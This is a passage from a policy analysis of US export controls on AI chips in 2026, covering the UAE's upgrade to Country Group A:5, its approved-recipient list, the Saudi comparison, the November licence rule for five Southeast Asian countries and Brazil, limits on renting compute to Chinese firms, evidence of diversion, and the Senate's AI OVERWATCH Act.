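BIS first proposed a much wider exception. *Export Control Modernization* (Federal Register, 2010) would have let 37 destinations receive most kinds of controlled goods, two more receive less sensitive goods, and another 125 receive less sensitive goods for civilian use. The final version, *Export Control Reform Initiative* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011), kept 36 destinations on the main list and put eight, including India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, on a lower one. These lists correspond to today's A:5 and A:6.

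The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the chosen countries as having a relatively low risk of diversion, but it gave no test that a country could try to pass. When commenters questioned the limits on certain countries, BIS replied that it had set them "for foreign policy reasons". Its current guidance explains that Group A consists of members of the four main export-control groups and countries eligible for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). This is circular for A:5, which is itself a list of countries eligible for STA.

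However, the original 36 countries fit an unwritten pattern, as each belongs to at least three of the four groups in the current BIS table. South Africa also belongs to three but started on the lower list, so membership alone did not keep a country off it.

India fitted the pattern when it became the 37th country in A:5 in August 2018. It had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. The Department of Commerce's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) bases the decision on India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three of the four export control regimes. India had not joined the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China had opposed its admission.

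The UAE broke the pattern. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, reported that it would be the only A:5 country outside the multilateral groups, and the BIS table bears this out. The other 37 countries each belong to at least three groups, while the UAE belongs to none. (The UAE is not among the few members that BIS leaves out of its columns.)

| | India, 2018 | UAE, 2026 |
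|---|---|---|
| Major Defense Partner since | 2016 | 2024 |
| Main export-control groups joined | Three of four | None |
| Previous position | A:6 | Groups of concern D:3 and D:4 |
| Who can receive goods under STA | Buyers generally | Government agencies and eight US companies |
| Who could receive AI chips without a licence | Most buyers | Government agencies and ten companies |

There is a case for ignoring the four groups, since Russia has a veto in Wassenaar and a strict membership test would give it a say in which countries the United States trusts. But India at least had to satisfy dozens of other governments before it joined A:5, whereas the United States alone decided on the UAE.

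### BIS's reasons for promoting the UAE

BIS set out its case in the rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, and in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The reasons fall under alliance, verification and commerce:

| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Major Defense Partner since September 2024 | Alliance |
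| Decades of work against Iran and the groups it backs | Alliance |
| A "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 | Alliance |
| The UAE's own system for controlling sensitive trade | Verification |
| A US export control officer based in the country | Verification |
| Largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a global logistics hub | Commerce |
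| More than $1 trillion invested in the United States | Commerce |
| A promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure | Commerce |

The military reasons explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but they are little evidence about whether chips would stay there. They also don't explain why the reward was placement in A:5, since Israel fought in the same operation and is still in A:6.

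The verification reasons are more relevant to chips, but BIS gave little evidence for them. It called the UAE a regional leader in trade controls and wrote that the BIS officer there works closely with local authorities. It did not publish how many shipments the officer had checked, how many had gone missing, or which Emirati laws it had compared with American ones. Australia and Britain, by contrast, had to meet written conditions set by Congress before they got their exemption for arms. BIS also did not invite comments on the UAE rule, which took effect the day it was made public. US law allows this for rules involving foreign affairs, but nobody outside the government could challenge the evidence beforehand.

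BIS's figure of $1 trillion in Emirati "foreign direct investment" is hard to believe. The term normally means building businesses or buying large stakes in them. Japan is the largest direct investor in the United States, and its direct investment there totaled less than $1 trillion in 2024, according to the Commerce Department's own statistics. The Emirati figure probably includes shares and bonds, or money that the UAE has only promised.

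BIS also praised the UAE's logistics as a trading hub, but explained that American and Emirati officials have to stop illicit buyers from using the same network to divert goods. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the old classification as a "mixed signal" because it treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. But a country can be both, since a friendly country may be a good place to base aircraft even if its busy ports make servers hard to track.

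BIS let any buyer in India use STA, but in the UAE it limited both STA and licence-free chips to recipients it had approved by name. This suggests that it was not confident Emirati officials could stop diversion. The UAE seems to have gained its place in A:5 through alliance and investment, but because of doubts about verification, an ordinary Emirati company gained little from it.

### The approved list

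BIS put the names in a new annex to its regulations, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. G42 is an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, Core42 is its cloud-computing company, and MGX is a state-backed investment firm.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
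| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | No, but BIS will "favorably review" applications | No |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other buyers | No | No |

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widened access to licence exceptions for recipients that BIS had approved, but left the underlying controls in place. Some press reports wrongly gave the impression that the UAE no longer needed licences for chips and military goods.

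The whole country benefited somewhat from leaving the two groups of concern, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology). For example, an American company can now take a military drone to a trade show in Dubai under a licence exception, and Americans face fewer restrictions on helping with Emirati drone programmes. BIS also said STA would cover equipment for oil and gas production, but it excluded state-owned companies, which dominate the Emirati oil industry, unless they win individual approval.

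BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of form-filling worth $950. These figures are a poor measure of the rule's importance because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

STA approval may also make it easier for Emiratis to invest in American technology companies. Foreign investors in some sensitive technology companies have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel that reviews such deals for security risks. They can avoid some mandatory filings if they could receive the company's technology under STA. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, expect companies on the approved list to face fewer filings. But the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), thinks the Emirati government is the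 only Emirati investor likely to benefit for now, because G42 and Core42 can receive chips but cannot use STA.

MGX's treatment drew the sharpest political criticism. BIS gave no specific reason for singling the firm out. Its promise to MGX appears only in the introduction to the rule, so the firm still has to apply for licences. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article, MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. Without a stated reason from BIS, outsiders cannot rule out that MGX received a favour, though the payment does not prove that it did.

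### Two racks for Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company sells one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs to Core42 in Abu Dhabi and another to a state-owned oil company in the same city.

For the first sale, the exporter checks that the approved list includes the party that finally receives the chips and every end user, and that their entries cover AI chips. Here both are Core42. The exporter must also check the sale against the rules that apply everywhere. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), companies with Chinese headquarters still need a licence, as do exporters who know that a buyer will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If none of these restrictions applies, the rack can leave the same day, and BIS does not limit how many more can follow.

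If Core42 also wants American thermal cameras to guard the building, it may need a licence for them because it has no STA approval. Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary could receive both the rack and the cameras without a licence.

The oil company needs a licence for its rack even though its owner, the Emirati state, does not. The company can also ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to send the answer. Officials consider American security and foreign-policy interests, and whether the company is able to follow export rules and has done so in the past. The process could be a little quicker than an average licence application, and approval is worth far more than a licence because an approved company can order any number of chips. The rule does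 not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps to review licences.

Core42 needs a licence to sell its rack to the oil company, which is not on the list. But it can probably rent the rack's computing power to the oil company over the internet, since BIS has not generally treated cloud customers as recipients of the chips. The list therefore controls who owns and runs the machines much more than who uses them.

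### Becoming American by April

G42 and Core42 are approved for only 270 days. BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list, as any other Emirati company would. Under a stricter note to the list, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the companies may need that notice even if they become American.

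BIS also did not define "US company". If the term means a company registered in the United States, G42 could meet the condition simply by setting up a parent company in Delaware. If it means a company whose headquarters and managers are in the United States, G42 would have to reorganise. If it means majority American ownership, G42's Emirati owners would have to give up control. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake would satisfy only a very loose definition of the term.

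The condition makes most sense as a test of where a company is headquartered. The United States has more power over a company whose managers and assets are on its territory, because it can investigate them, subpoena their records and prosecute them without another government's help. Registration in Delaware alone would provide only a little of that power. BIS trusted the UAE enough to put it in the same group as Germany, but it does not ask German cloud companies to become American, which suggests that A:5 status had not made Emirati ownership acceptable in the long run.

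### Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, eight months before the UAE rule, the Commerce Department gave the two countries the same access. It authorised exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to the UAE's G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Each approval came to 2.1 billion TPP, about 2.7 times the basic national cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for each country for 2025 to 2027.

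Saudi Arabia seemed to be becoming the closer ally. That month Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, and the two governments signed a defence agreement and an AI partnership. Trump announced that he was making Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, and the crown prince raised a promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House presented the defence agreement, which was not a treaty approved by the Senate, mostly as a way to strengthen deterrence, make work easier for American arms companies and share costs.

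| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Official title | Major Defense Partner | Major non-NATO ally |
| Main export-control groups joined | None | None |
| Chips authorised in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| US Country Groups, late 2026 | A:5 and B | B, D:3 and D:4 |
| AI chips without a licence | Approved recipients | None under the country rule |

Saudi Arabia has a firmer security title than the UAE but has had less access to chips, so titles don't determine access. Saudi Arabia still needs licences because it is in Country Group D:4, which covers missile technology, and not in A:5 or A:6. The legal reason Humain has to apply for AI chips therefore concerns missiles rather than AI.

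BIS has not explained why it promoted the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. Both countries promised enormous investments, so investment does not clearly distinguish them. The war with Iran is a likelier reason, because it began after the November approvals and BIS cited the UAE's part in it. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy towards Iran. American officials may also have judged Emirati export controls to be better, but they published no comparison.

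Saudi companies are building AI businesses despite the licence requirement. In August 2026 Humain and the American chipmaker AMD launched a ready-made computing system for companies new to AI, including oil, finance and manufacturing firms, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Licensing is a poor fit for this kind of product because a licence normally covers only the end users it names. If the systems contain controlled chips, Humain cannot simply sell them to whichever Saudi company places an order.

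Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other Gulf countries. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. This makes further special arrangements more likely, because there would be no general list for Saudi Arabia to join. But no other Gulf country had a similar rule by early December, and even Qatar still needed licences despite its chip deal.

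### Ties to China

The main objection to trusting either country is its relationship with China. G42 had invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had used equipment from Huawei. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 because of its links to Chinese companies, some of which he said were tied to China's military. G42 denied such connections. It said it was removing Chinese equipment, and in February it said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42.

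These links justify checks on G42, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do now. Investments are fairly easy to verify, while informal contacts and the movement of engineers are much harder to trace, and there is little public information about them.

By July 2026, critics were more worried about China renting chips than about smuggling. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports their fear that G42's computing power could be leased to Beijing. Renting out computing power is central to G42's plans. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said the UAE could export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The company plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt would run about 500,000 GB300s,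 at roughly two kilowatts each including cooling, which is 14 times as many as Commerce authorised for G42 in November 2025.

The UAE rule made this risk harder to control for a few months. Officials had used licences for some earlier shipments to forbid buyers from serving Chinese AI companies, but G42 no longer needed a licence. The remaining restrictions on training models for Chinese customers applied only when someone knew, or had reason to know, that the purpose was military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. G42 may have made further promises in private. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had built security and compliance systems to meet the terms of earlier approvals, but the published rule does not require G42 to keep its system running.

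In November, BIS closed much of the gap with its remote-access rule. The rule covers a data centre in Abu Dhabi once the centre gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than 200 GB300s. To enforce it, American officials have to know who the customers are, but a Chinese company can rent through a front company in a third country.

Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the rule's main beneficiaries, rejects the criticism. He says the change will make AI more secure and that some of the commentary on it was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). In the framework it signed with the United States in May 2025, the Emirati government agreed to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. BIS cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion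 as a reason for the upgrade, though its press release is more specific about the promised investments than about any change in Emirati law.

Saudi Arabia has comparable ties to Chinese technology companies. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and a venture fund owned by Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. Saudi officials have tended to treat such ties as negotiable. The head of Alat, a state-owned technology investor, said in 2024 that Alat would pull out of China if the United States asked it to. As long as Saudi buyers need licences, American officials can make that request each time Humain applies for chips.

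## Five partner countries placed under licence in November 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE up its country lists, but in November it tightened controls on five other countries that were also on good terms with Washington. Since 19 November, exporters have generally needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Thailand and Brazil are major non-NATO allies, and Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica.

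The same rule limits how much computing power a data centre in any country can rent to Chinese companies. The licence requirement for the five countries is meant to stop buyers from shipping chips on to China, while the rental limit covers chips that stay in the data centre.

### What the rule requires

In the rule, BIS describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies need a licence to export the chips to these countries or resell them there. The commerce secretary can add any other country to the group after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, but must consult both to add a single company to the UAE's approved list.

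Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Amazon could therefore bring Rubin racks into Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without a licence, while a Japanese company building there would have to apply for one, even though Japan is a treaty ally with strict controls of its own. American officials can investigate an American parent company more easily, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over those from other countries in a fast-growing market.

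Local chip designers face new obstacles too. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a customer's design is a restricted AI chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. A Singaporean start-up that designs an advanced chip for a harmless purpose may therefore find it harder to get the chip made.

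BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. More unusually, BIS (2026) announced, without giving a reason, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The White House may therefore have wanted to act quickly.

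BIS also warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion by downgrading them in the export control system, restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or blacklisting individual companies. If downgraded, Singapore could lose its place in Country Group A:6. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are not in Group A, but BIS could put them in one of the groups of concern.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

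*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer a US agency was already mapping how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to buy the chips anywhere in the world. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of that requirement, because a company that rents a chip can do much the same work as one that owns it.

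The control applies once a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | about 86 |

That is very little by the standards of leading AI developers. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the largest models. A Chinese company could still use them to train a small model or run a larger one for customers.

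A Malaysian company that already owns ten racks of 72 Rubin GPUs in Johor could rent one rack to a game studio in Shenzhen without a licence, because the rack's TPP is about 10 million. If it then rented a second rack to a bank in Shanghai, the total would be about 20 million and it would need an American licence, although no chip had moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company had no part in the original export. The company would still need a licence if the second rack were in another building, provided the two sites were networked to work as one.

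But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese customer could rent 80 Rubins from each of twenty unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model across those sites would be much easier, since each site can answer different users. The rule therefore leaves some room for Chinese developers to move their training to China and run their models overseas, which the research firm SemiAnalysis expects they may do, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

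Operators also have to find out who their customers are. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, an analysis of Southeast Asia's choices, warns that many Chinese technology companies use holding companies in places with little transparency, such as the British Virgin Islands, and that data-centre operators and local regulators often lack reliable ownership records. An operator that unknowingly rents to a front company may not have the "knowledge" that triggers the control, but BIS expects it to investigate.

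The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be even harder to police. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese video company can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad for its recommendations. The same chips can usually train a language model, and an inspector won't be able to tell which use they are serving by counting them. Supercomputers posed the same problem in the 1990s.

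Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. Operators have a reasonable complaint, because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover cloud computing.

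Officials will review applications case by case, but a Chinese company that wants chips for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If it rents the same chips from a Malaysian company, the application starts without that presumption, so renting gives it a better chance of using them.

### What the five countries had offered

The five have very different relationships with the United States:

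| Country | Defence treaty with the US | Other security ties | Main export-control groups joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | Major Security Cooperation Partner; lets US forces use its bases | None |
| Malaysia | No | Joint military exercises | None |
| Thailand | Manila Pact, 1954 | Major non-NATO ally since 2003 | None |
| Indonesia | No | Joint military exercises | None |
| Brazil | Rio Treaty, 1947 | Major non-NATO ally since 2019 | Two of four |

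Thailand is the clearest case of an ally that lost licence-free access to chips. The Philippines, another treaty ally in Southeast Asia, is in the same basic Country Group that Thailand was in, but exporters still need no licence to send chips there. BIS must have based its decision on something other than the treaties.

Singapore's treatment is harder to reconcile with BIS's categories. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to Singapore, which is in A:6 and in no group of concern, but they still don't need one for Israel, which is in A:6 and in three groups of concern.

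Malaysia was placed under licence in November 2026 even though it had made the most specific promise of the five countries. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, it agreed to align itself with American export controls on sensitive technology and to prevent its companies from undermining them. In July 2025, it had already begun to require a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Fulcrum describes this as the quickest response in the region.

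American officials could defend this by arguing that a promise to align is worth little until a government can enforce it. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, inadvertently supported that argument when he asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 1 December 2026) reported that he asked because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers. The 2025 permit covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so officials could not learn from it alone who holds the chips that stay.

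Five countries with an elevated risk of diversion now face almost the same rule as the UAE, which BIS had put in its most trusted group. In all six, the large American cloud companies can import AI chips without a licence, while ordinary local companies have to apply for one. The main difference is that the UAE also won exemptions for its government agencies and, for now, two Emirati companies.

### Evidence of diversion

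BIS published little to support its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) notes that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence and does not establish whether new licences would work better than enforcing the old rules. BIS also gave no figure for how much computing power restricted users were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The public evidence comes from criminal cases, leaks and outside estimates.

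Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, is the largest case. It allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 190,000 chips, or fewer if the price included servers. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, only some of which may have ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors.

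The physical evidence so far is suggestive. Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there in 2026, in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found unused server racks without their processors. The chips were apparently never installed there, but the empty racks do not show where they went. According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), Megaspeed was also building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor, so it had an apparently legitimate use for a great many chips.

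In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would receive servers that then went to Malaysia. A minister valued the transactions at about $390 million. In May 2026 American authorities flagged a Bangkok company connected to Thailand's national AI plans for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If the allegation is true, a government's support for a buyer does little to guarantee where the chips will end up.

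Estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It worked largely from public reports, and the wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knew. SemiAnalysis now puts the figure at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about 1.1 million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking, or 750,000 GB300s.

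The two estimates could both be right, since smuggling may have grown quickly after 2024 and the later figure probably covers a longer period. Megaspeed's alleged shipments alone would exceed the think tank's median for a whole year, so the bottom of the think tank's range looks too low. However, SemiAnalysis sells its data, and outsiders cannot easily check a total built from private sources.

None of these figures should include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Renting was generally legal until November, and the chips stayed where the exporter had said they would be. A customs inspection can catch smuggling but not renting, though critics sometimes treat the two as one problem.

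### Why trade data are a poor guide

Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales has caused much suspicion. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue in 2025, while only 1% of the chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because suppliers send them straight to their final destinations. This is plausible, since multinational companies often place orders through a regional office. The gap therefore measures how much business companies bill through Singapore. It may include some diverted chips, but it is impossible to tell how many from these percentages.

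Ordinary customs statistics are no better. Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?* gives the region's exports of integrated circuits to China, which can be compared with the licence rules after November 2026:

| Country | Integrated circuits exported to China, 2023 | Licence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $19.1 billion | New |
| Malaysia | $13.3 billion | New |
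| Vietnam | $6.8 billion (2022) | Already required |
| Philippines | $3.3 billion | Not required |
| Thailand | $0.8 billion | New |
| Indonesia | $0.04 billion | New |

If officials had chosen countries by their chip trade with China, they would have picked the Philippines well ahead of Indonesia. But these figures include every kind of chip, from phone memory to parts for washing machines, and most of the trade is legal. AI chips usually travel inside servers, which customs services count as computers. A smuggler may also describe them as something else, as Toshiba Machine did with its milling machines.

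### How many sites can inspectors visit?

In June 2025, BIS officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore, inspecting goods, documents and compliance with the stated end use. The visit followed a separate investigation by Singapore's police and customs into several companies. The police eventually gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. Seventeen months after the BIS visit, the US government still suspected Megaspeed of diversion, so the visit had not settled where all the chips were.

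They can't make many such visits. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security found that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). An officer who visited two a week and did nothing else would need more than a year to see them all. Many may hold no restricted chips, but the officer would first have to find out which ones do.

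The new licences should help with this. Each application names a buyer, and American officials can refuse it before the chips leave. Monthly reports cover the American companies that do not have to apply. Together, the applications and reports give Washington the customer records that Malaysia has been asking for. If the United States shared them, Malaysian customs officers could check far more sites than one American could. However, the reliability of those checks would depend on the officers' independence, and a government that has attracted billions in investment has a reason to avoid strict inspections.

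### How the governments responded

Singapore offered to help without accepting that it had to enforce American law. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that its ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies. Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there and would act against any that used the country to get around other countries' controls, though Singapore does not enforce those controls itself. Britain and Germany took a similar position on American computers in the 1990s, and nobody threatened to downgrade them for it.

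On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access". The two governments were also in touch about the investigations into Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Singapore has more to bargain with than its neighbours because its own export controls are already strong and it can offer inspections immediately.

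Malaysia's position changed over two weeks. On 13 November, before the rule came out, its trade ministry was already checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done so legally. On 18 November Johari told data-centre operators to comply with the American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A day later a deputy minister promised to review shipments with the help of customs and other agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*, 2026).

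Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is nearly the reverse of the rule's location requirement, which exempts American buyers and applies to everyone else. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, some of it Chinese, so Anwar had good reason to reassure those other investors. Washington still decides whether to license their chips, even if Malaysia stays open to them.

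Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a hub for sending these goods to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Neither response created a new law. Fulcrum noted in early 2025 that some Southeast Asian countries had no export control law, which leaves their officials with few ways to stop a shipment.

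By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of this business may return once BIS starts granting licences, and some is presumably the Chinese business the rule was meant to stop.

### Allies, hubs and data centres

On the evidence available, trading hubs and new data centres predict diversion better than alliances do. The alleged routes ran through a treaty ally, a close defence partner and two countries with looser ties. All four had companies that could plausibly order thousands of chips. A smuggler needs a buyer that looks credible to Nvidia, and a server warehouse attracts less attention in Johor than in a country with no data centres. The Cold War offers some support too, since Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were both in countries that had defence treaties and belonged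 to CoCom.

Strong controls seem to matter less than one might hope. Singapore had the best controls in the region, yet Megaspeed was based there. Singapore's police did investigate, and the alleged diversion took place largely through subsidiaries elsewhere, which suggests that a country can control its own ports well and still host the company that organises the trade.

Brazil fits this account less well. It is a large market with growing data centres, but the major public cases involve Southeast Asia, and BIS has not explained what it found in Brazil. Officials may have intelligence they cannot publish. They may also have wanted to cover a likely next route before smugglers moved there, which would be a sensible precaution but not a response to evidence of diversion.

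Known cases are also an imperfect guide, because investigators have concentrated on Southeast Asia and so have found more there. A smaller flow through a country such as Germany or Japan might have gone unnoticed, because exporters need no licence for most buyers there and BIS sees fewer records of who bought what.

Comparing countries properly requires knowing how many chips each received, how many of those chips inspectors looked for, and how many they found missing. A hundred missing chips would be much more alarming in a country that had imported a thousand than in one that had imported a million. BIS has published none of these numbers for any of the five countries. By early 2027, licence applications and monthly reports will show BIS how many chips were received, but only in the places where it now requires those documents.

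## A strict allies-only rule applied to twelve countries

BIS has never defined an ally in its chip rules. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would define an "allied country" as any country that was in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in April with five senators from both parties.

A country is in Group A if it has a mark in any of the group's six columns. In August 2026 BIS listed 49 foreign countries in the group, not counting the United Arab Emirates, which had joined a month earlier. The 49 include Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. The Philippines and Thailand, which have defence treaties with the United States, are not in the group, and neither are two NATO members, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

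### What the definition does in the bill

The definition would not block a single sale. The bill's restrictions apply to "countries of concern", meaning China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state adds. If a buyer is in one of these countries, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there, the April text sets these rules:

- **Chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200.** The Commerce Department must send the licence application to two congressional committees, with several security certifications, at least 30 days before approving it.
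- **Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more.** Commerce must refuse. Nvidia's GB300, at 60,000, is well above the line.
- **Data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026.** Commerce must refuse these from a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip to sit just below 21,000, as it designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit.

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) traces the 30-day notice to the law on arms sales, which shortens the notice to 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales under that law, and none has succeeded. The notice mostly gives members time to ask questions and a chance to embarrass the administration.

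Allied countries appear in only two passages of the Senate text. In one, Congress asks for a strategy report that includes what China would gain from chips and chipmaking tools made in the United States and allied countries. In the other, it tells Commerce to "consider options" for extending a licence exemption to certain allied countries. That exemption, which is for American companies, would have a larger effect outside China than any other provision in the bill.

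Suppose Amazon, a Japanese cloud company and Saudi Arabia's Humain each want to install Rubin racks in Riyadh. All three now need a licence. Under the April text, Amazon would no longer need one if Commerce had designated it a "trusted United States person" and it kept ownership and control of the chips. Humain and the Japanese company would still have to apply, even though the bill defines Japan as an allied country. Amazon could use the exemption everywhere except Hong Kong, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

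To earn the designation, an American company would have to:

- keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of investors based in countries of concern;
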